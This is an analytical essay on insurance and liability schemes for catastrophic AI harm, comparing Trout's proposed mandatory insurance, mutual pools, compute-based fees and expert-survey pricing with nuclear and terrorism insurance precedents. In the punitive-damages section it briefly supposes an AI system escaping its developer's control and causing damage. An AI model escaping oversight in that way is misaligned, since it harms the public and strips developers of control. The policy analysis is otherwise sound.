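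Schwarcz and Wolff have the stronger argument against the broad mandate, where Trout himself expects competing insurers to skimp on research. Their evidence applies less well to the narrow mandate. They say that insurers competing in a growing market will avoid spending heavily on technical expertise, but a single insurer whose customers must buy from it would not have that reason to economize. It would still have to keep up with a fast-changing technology whose experts mostly work for the companies it insures. ANI's example only partly supports Trout here, because it shows that a pool can hire specialists and inspect its customers but may still set prices largely by size and location.

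### Insurers and public regulators in nuclear safety

In the same article, Trout says that critical safety incidents at American nuclear plants have fallen by more than a factor of ten, "in no small part thanks to insurers." He does not estimate how much of the decline insurers caused, which would be hard because several bodies were inspecting the same plants.

The timing suggests that public regulation was responsible for much of the improvement in reactor safety. Reactor owners had been carrying compulsory insurance for more than twenty years when Three Mile Island melted down in 1979. Afterwards the Nuclear Regulatory Commission paid much more attention to severe accidents. It set safety goals in 1986, and in 1988 it had every plant start looking for its own weak points. A second round of reviews, completed in 1999, covered earthquakes, fires and other hazards and led to further regulatory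 action. Arceneaux and colleagues say that such examinations can reveal weaknesses that plants can fix at low cost.

The industry's own inspectors were also important, and here insurers did contribute. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer owned jointly by the utilities, requires its members to join INPO. In one case, after a utility ignored INPO's warnings, INPO took them to the company's board and to the Commission, and the utility's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. The 2024 paper uses this case to show how powerful private oversight can be, but it also lists the constant threat of government action among the reasons self-regulation worked. AI insurers would lack that support without a strong regulator.

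Schwarcz and Wolff want the government to require audits, tests and reports of AI harms now, instead of waiting for insurers. They note that Congress did not pass a general cyber incident-reporting law for critical infrastructure until 2022, ten years after the Homeland Security meeting. Trout agrees that companies should disclose more and welcomed California's 2025 law requiring large AI companies to report their safeguards. He also admits that effective private regulation might leave the government with less expertise of its own, though he thinks private and public regulation can support each other. For example, insurers helped develop the airbag and then lobbied for a law requiring it.

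### Estimating losses before a disaster

After reviewing other catastrophes, Trout distinguishes between risks that insurers know about and risks that never occurred to them. Life insurers had planned for pandemics and came through COVID-19 fairly well. But before September 11, 2001, insurers typically included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and the price of each dollar of coverage at Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold. Trout therefore suggests that insurers, perhaps with the government, should regularly look for new ways that AI could cause a disaster.

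Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, propose that the federal government run an exercise for AI catastrophes like the one it runs for terrorism. Since the 2001 attacks, the government has shared the cost of extreme terrorism losses with insurers. As part of that program, the Treasury describes an imaginary attack each year and asks insurers what it would cost them. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists explode a hijacked cargo plane over data centers in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. All but the smallest insurers in the program must answer, and at least 90 percent do. The program costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year.

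This could help an insurer decide how large a policy it can safely sell, and it might reveal that a single AI failure would trigger claims on many policies at once. Carpenter and colleagues admit that AI disasters could be much larger than the attacks in the Treasury's scenarios and set off one another. The exercise also estimates only the cost of a disaster, not its likelihood. To set a premium, an insurer would still need to estimate that likelihood and know which developers were taking more care than others.

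## Industry loss-sharing and the government backstop

The $2 billion policy that Trout would mandate would cover only a small part of a very large AI disaster. In the nuclear system, once a reactor's own policy is exhausted, the other reactor owners pay through a retrospective premium. Trout doesn't mention that pool in either of the two 2024 papers. In the one on liability, Trout instead discusses two bodies that the utilities created after Three Mile Island: the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants, and Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer.

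### How reactor owners police each other

After the accident, reactor owners saw that the public and regulators would hold one company's failure against all of them. INPO therefore inspects every member's plants, grades the operators, recommends improvements, and shares methods that have worked elsewhere. It relies mostly on peer pressure. Managers of a badly run plant have to answer to people who understand reactors and whose own businesses are at risk.

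NEIL adds a financial penalty by requiring INPO membership and using INPO's inspections to set premiums. Trout points out that American Nuclear Insurers was already covering the plants when Three Mile Island melted down. He takes this as a sign that mutuals control risk better than insurers with outside shareholders, though he admits that nobody knows how many accidents there would have been without American Nuclear Insurers.

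Shared reputation can also encourage secrecy. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging evidence about both companies began to come out. According to Trout, other plant owners pressed for a settlement to prevent more bad publicity, and the case ended abruptly.

NEIL also differs from the mutual Trout wants for AI because it pays utilities for damage to their own plants and for the cost of long outages. American Nuclear Insurers covers harm to the public. A utility that neglects safety may destroy its own multibillion-dollar reactor, whereas an AI developer could cause a disaster on other people's computers without damaging its own model. The other members of an AI mutual would therefore need to press it harder on safety.

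Trout discusses the retrospective pool only in a footnote to his December 2025 article, where he treats it as a disappointment. Congress required reactor owners to share each other's losses in 1975, but they didn't form a mutual insurer or an effective self-policing body until after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Trout suggests that a payment due only after a disaster motivates companies less than a yearly premium does.

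The early pool was a weak test of whether sharing losses makes utilities inspect each other's plants, because they could easily afford the charge. An owner could owe at most $5 million per reactor, or about $18 million in 2019 dollars. In a 1976 study for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the finance professor Ronald Melicher found that utilities could pay that much without undue strain.

### A mutual or a joint underwriting association

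Trout would let AI developers form their own mutual insurer, which would return surplus premiums to its members. Members could lend it engineers, as companies do in the nuclear industry. To push developers toward this option, he would threaten them with a joint underwriting association, which the government would more or less force insurers to create. Developers would have to buy from it at higher prices. Trout expects the association to have a more adversarial relationship with developers and to spend less on preventing losses than a mutual would, but he still considers it an excellent second choice.

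A mutual could help with two problems. Developers might *free-ride*, leaving rivals to pay for the safety work that protects the whole industry's reputation. Even well-meaning developers face the *unilateralist's curse*, in which the most mistaken member of a group decides what happens. Suppose five developers each have an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model to be safe. The chance that at least one releases it is 41 percent. Policyholders elect a mutual's board, so each developer would have some say over what the others do.

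The mutual's members would be rivals, however, and agreements between rivals can break antitrust law. Trout notes that the McCarran-Ferguson Act exempts insurers from much of federal antitrust law but not from the rules against boycotts, so the mutual couldn't arbitrarily exclude a developer. It would need published safety standards that it could apply to everyone, or excluding a developer on safety grounds might look like an attempt to shut out a competitor.

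In a September 2026 article, Trout, Kvist and Dattani argue that litigation is a poor way to learn from accidents because courts are slow and most cases end in settlements that lawyers draft without an expert investigation of what went wrong. The incident reviews they propose would help only if members reported honestly, and the Three Mile Island settlement is a reason to doubt that they always would.

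### Sharing losses among a few developers

In July 2026, Trout and colleagues took a more favorable view of shared losses. They suggested *residual liability*, under which the rest of the industry would pay whatever a bankrupt developer still owed its victims. Benjamin Gil Friedman had proposed this in 2025. The version in Lawfare is modeled on state guaranty associations, through which insurers cover a failed competitor's claims.

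Under residual liability, the responsible developer would lose everything it had before its rivals paid anything, whereas the nuclear pool pays even if the company at fault is rich. Residual liability would therefore give the developer a stronger reason to be careful, and would give its rivals a reason to help it. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2025), firms that share this liability might agree to develop and share tools for alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

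Industry loss-sharing may not work with only a handful of companies. Suppose a disaster leaves $10 billion unpaid. Split among 95 nuclear reactors, that is about $105 million per reactor. If one of five AI developers caused the disaster and went bankrupt, the other four would owe $2.5 billion each. Members of a small pool have more reason to watch each other, because each would pay a quarter of the bill instead of about 1 percent. But the bill is also more likely to bankrupt a second member, leaving the remaining three to pay even more.

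The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has repeatedly checked whether reactor owners could pay. In 1998 it found that charges of up to $50 million per reactor per year would have little effect on four sample companies, while $150 million would be unacceptable for all of them. An AI pool would need similar tests. Equal shares would make little sense for a group that includes both Alphabet and young start-ups.

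A disaster could also make developers poorer just when they had to pay into the pool. Trout and colleagues warn that a catastrophic AI failure could cause stock sell-offs, tighter credit and regulatory clampdowns. Start-ups that depend on investors would then struggle to raise money to compensate a competitor's victims. Utilities would also suffer after a meltdown, but their customers would still need electricity.

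AI developers would probably demand a limit on what they could owe. At a 2002 Senate hearing, Quattrochi, a representative of American Nuclear Insurers, said that "very, very few, if any" utilities would accept responsibility for an accident on the other side of the country without a cap. But a capped pool might not cover the largest disasters, so the government would act as a backstop.

### The government's share

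Trout and colleagues describe the Price-Anderson Act as a three-tier system in which insurers pay about $500 million, the nuclear industry pays about $13 billion, and the government pays the rest. They suggest a similar structure for AI. Their industry figure is somewhat out of date and, more seriously, they are wrong that the government pays the rest. For large reactors, Congress promises in the Act only to review the accident, a promise that Arceneaux and colleagues call "not an indemnity or a government guarantee of funding."

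A guaranteed third tier for AI would be a new commitment, not a copy of current nuclear law. The closest nuclear precedent is the federal indemnity that large reactors had until 1982 and small ones still have. Arceneaux and colleagues report that the Commission saw no need to bring it back for large reactors, though it might reconsider if many plants closed. They list certainty of payment and low cost to industry as advantages of the indemnity. They include moral hazard among the disadvantages, because an owner that pays the same for a large release as for a smaller one has less financial reason to focus on preventing the large one.

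Trout argues for a formal backstop on the grounds that an informal one already exists. The government can't credibly promise to abandon disaster victims or let a critical industry collapse, and Trout thinks major developers may be counting on this. If taxpayers will probably pay anyway, the government could at least ask developers for something beforehand, such as security measures, disclosure or a premium. It could also give insurers summary scores from classified tests of whether a model helps people build weapons.

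The terrorism insurance program shows how a government backstop can go wrong. Trout and colleagues call it "a straight subsidy" and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard. They regard Price-Anderson more favorably, noting that it has earned the government a modest net profit. But that profit doesn't show that the price was right, because an insurer that charges far too little for a rare disaster still profits every year until the disaster happens.

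### Fees for federal indemnity

Trout's main criticism of the Act concerns the price of the federal indemnity. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *§ 140.7 Fees* sets a top rate of $30 a year for every 1,000 kilowatts (one megawatt) of heat that a reactor is licensed to produce. Unit 2 at Indian Point in New York had a rating of 3,216 megawatts, so its fee at the top rate would be 3,216 × $30, or $96,480 a year. In return, the government would cover up to $500 million of damage. To break even, it could pay out the full amount only about once every 5,200 reactor-years.

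The fee for Indian Point would have been the same however well its operators ran it. Trout concludes that the fee could have encouraged care only in choosing a reactor's maximum power during design. The rate falls in steps as the owner's required private cover rises and the federal share shrinks, but this doesn't reward safety either.

The criticism applies mainly to the past and to small reactors. Large reactors no longer receive the indemnity, so they pay only a nominal fee of $100 a year, or $1,000 if the owner uses a certified financial statement to guarantee its retrospective premiums. The Commission spends about $45 collecting the $100 fee. Small reactors still get federal cover very cheaply. One that produces 250 megawatts of heat would pay $7,500 a year for almost half a billion dollars of protection.

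### A fee for each training run

Trout calls the government program in his second 2024 paper the AI Disaster Insurance Program. Developers would have to join if they trained models above a certain level of *effective compute*, which is the number of calculations in a training run multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so a run with twice the algorithmic efficiency counts double.

A government agency, such as the Department of Homeland Security, would estimate how much harm various disasters would do. It would then survey experts, perhaps once a year, on how likely each disaster was. For example, it might ask them for the probability that a model trained with a given amount of compute would cause a particular disaster within a given time. The experts would include the developers, because they know things about their models that outsiders don't.

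The agency would use the answers to set a scale of fees that rose with effective compute and stayed fixed until the next survey. A developer would pay the fee for each training run and couldn't start a run unless it had taken part in the latest survey.

Suppose the experts estimate, on average, a 0.1 percent chance that a run will cause $200 billion of harm. A fee equal to the expected harm would be $200 million. If new safety methods led the experts to lower their estimate to 0.05 percent, the fee would fall to $100 million.

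But this fee could share part of the flaw Trout found in the nuclear fee. If it depended only on compute, a careful developer and a careless one would pay the same for runs of the same size, just as operators of equally powerful reactors did. Safety research would lower the fee for the whole industry, but a developer would get no discount for its own precautions. To reward them, the survey would have to cover each company separately. Trout mentions "individualized" fees but doesn't explain how the agency would calculate them.

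### The Bayesian Truth Serum

Normally you can reward forecasters by waiting to see who was right. That doesn't work for a disaster that may never happen, or that would leave nobody to collect the reward. Trout's solution is the *Bayesian Truth Serum*, a scoring method that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert answers a question and also predicts how the other experts will answer. An answer then earns an *information score*:

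log(actual share of experts who gave the answer / predicted share)

The predicted share is the geometric average of everyone's predictions. Suppose experts are asked whether a certain model has at least a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster. They predict that 15 percent of them will say yes, but 30 percent do. With natural logarithms, each expert who said yes scores log(0.30/0.15), or about +0.69. The other 70 percent said no, compared with a predicted 85 percent, so each of them scores log(0.70/0.85), or about −0.19. Prelec's full method also rewards people for predicting the others' answers well.

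The method gives higher scores to answers that are more common than people predicted. This encourages honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. If you believe the model is dangerous, you probably expect more experts to call it dangerous than someone who believes it is safe would expect. So you should expect your real opinion to be more common than people predicted, and to get the best score. This holds only if you also believe that enough of the others are answering honestly.

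Developers have a reason to lie, since lower estimates mean lower fees. Trout would make most of the respondents independent experts, which also limits how much a lie could lower the fees. In the $200 million example, if one developer among 100 respondents answered zero instead of 0.1 percent, the average would fall by only 1 percent and the developer would save $2 million. The government could offer a larger reward for honesty.

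He also suggests ignoring a developer's survey answers when calculating its own fee. The developer couldn't lower its own fee by lying, but it could still raise its competitors' fees. Trout sees this as useful because it would discourage developers from agreeing to understate the risk. However, it would also give each developer a reason to exaggerate the risk.

Trout's other safeguards are heavy fines for collusion, modest rewards for whistleblowers, and a ban on developers surveying experts shortly before the official survey. If experts had seen another poll's results, they would all predict the answers accurately, so no answer would be surprisingly common.

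There is little evidence that any of this would work for AI disasters. Trout cites one test of the method, which Ray Weaver and Prelec published in a marketing journal in 2013, and says more tests are needed. Even if the method worked perfectly, it would only reveal experts' honest beliefs, which could all be wrong. On his mentoring page, Trout calls predicting the losses well enough to charge for them "the critical challenge". He is looking for a collaborator to adapt existing forecasting methods and test them in surveys.

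### Using the fees and ending the program

Trout would spend some of the revenue on safety research through *quadratic financing*, which favors projects that many contributors support. To find a project's total funding, you add up the square roots of the contributions and square the result. If one developer gives $4 million, the government adds nothing. If four developers give $1 million each, the total is $16 million, of which the government pays $12 million. Developers could abuse this by funding each other's projects or posing as several contributors, so the program would need rules against both.

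The program would also have a *sunset clause*, either an expiration date or a schedule for moving responsibility to private companies. Price-Anderson is a partial precedent. In 1975, Senator Tunney argued that the indemnity had given a young industry time to build a safety record and become able to bear its own risks, and the industry replaced the federal money for large reactors. But that replacement depended on growth in the number of reactors, and there may never be many frontier AI developers.

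### Punitive damages as an alternative

Gabriel Weil would use the courts instead. Suppose an AI system escapes its developer's control and does $50 million of damage before anyone stops it. If the developer had also run a 1 percent risk of causing $500 billion of harm, a jury could add punitive damages of $5 billion, the expected cost of that larger disaster. Developers would then have to worry about disasters too large for them to pay for, because a smaller accident might make them liable for having risked one.

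Trout objects that no court has used punitive damages this way, and that doing so might violate constitutional due process. He also doubts that every uninsurable risk would produce a smaller accident first. Since juries' estimates would vary widely, a developer might decide that good lawyers were a better investment than safety research.

These are serious objections, but the last one also applies to Trout's program, which requires the same kind of probability estimate that he doubts juries can make. A survey would at least draw on specialists and treat every developer alike. Weil's approach has the advantage of starting from a real accident, with evidence and witnesses. The two approaches could be combined, with fees for risks that give no warning and punitive damages for near misses, although large punitive awards would conflict with Trout's aim of keeping liability insurable.

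### Who would pay for a $200 billion disaster

With $2 billion of required insurance and a $200 billion cap, a developer could owe $198 billion that its insurance would not cover. The table shows what might happen if one of five developers caused $200 billion of harm. It assumes that residual liability applies and that each of the other four could pay $20 billion, which is optimistic for start-ups.

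| Source of money | Developer with $50 billion | Developer with $400 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Required insurance | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| The developer's own assets | $50 billion | $198 billion |
| Four other developers | $80 billion | $0 |
| Still unpaid | $68 billion | $0 |

Without residual liability, the smaller developer's victims would bear $148 billion of their losses themselves unless Congress voted to help them. With a federal backstop, taxpayers would bear that amount, because Trout wants to spend the program's fees on research and other public programs instead of saving them for a payout.

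Investors could take on some of the risk through *catastrophe bonds*, which pay high interest but lose some or all of their value if a specified disaster happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) recommends them as a way to fill the gap and push developers toward stricter safety standards. Trout and colleagues are more doubtful, because these bonds provide only about 0.5 percent of coverage in the cyber insurance market and investors would know much less about the risk than developers.

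Losses from smaller disasters would be easier to share. If federal money began covering losses at $10 billion, as in the backstop Trout is now considering, private sources would have to add $8 billion to the $2 billion policy, or $1.6 billion from each of five developers.
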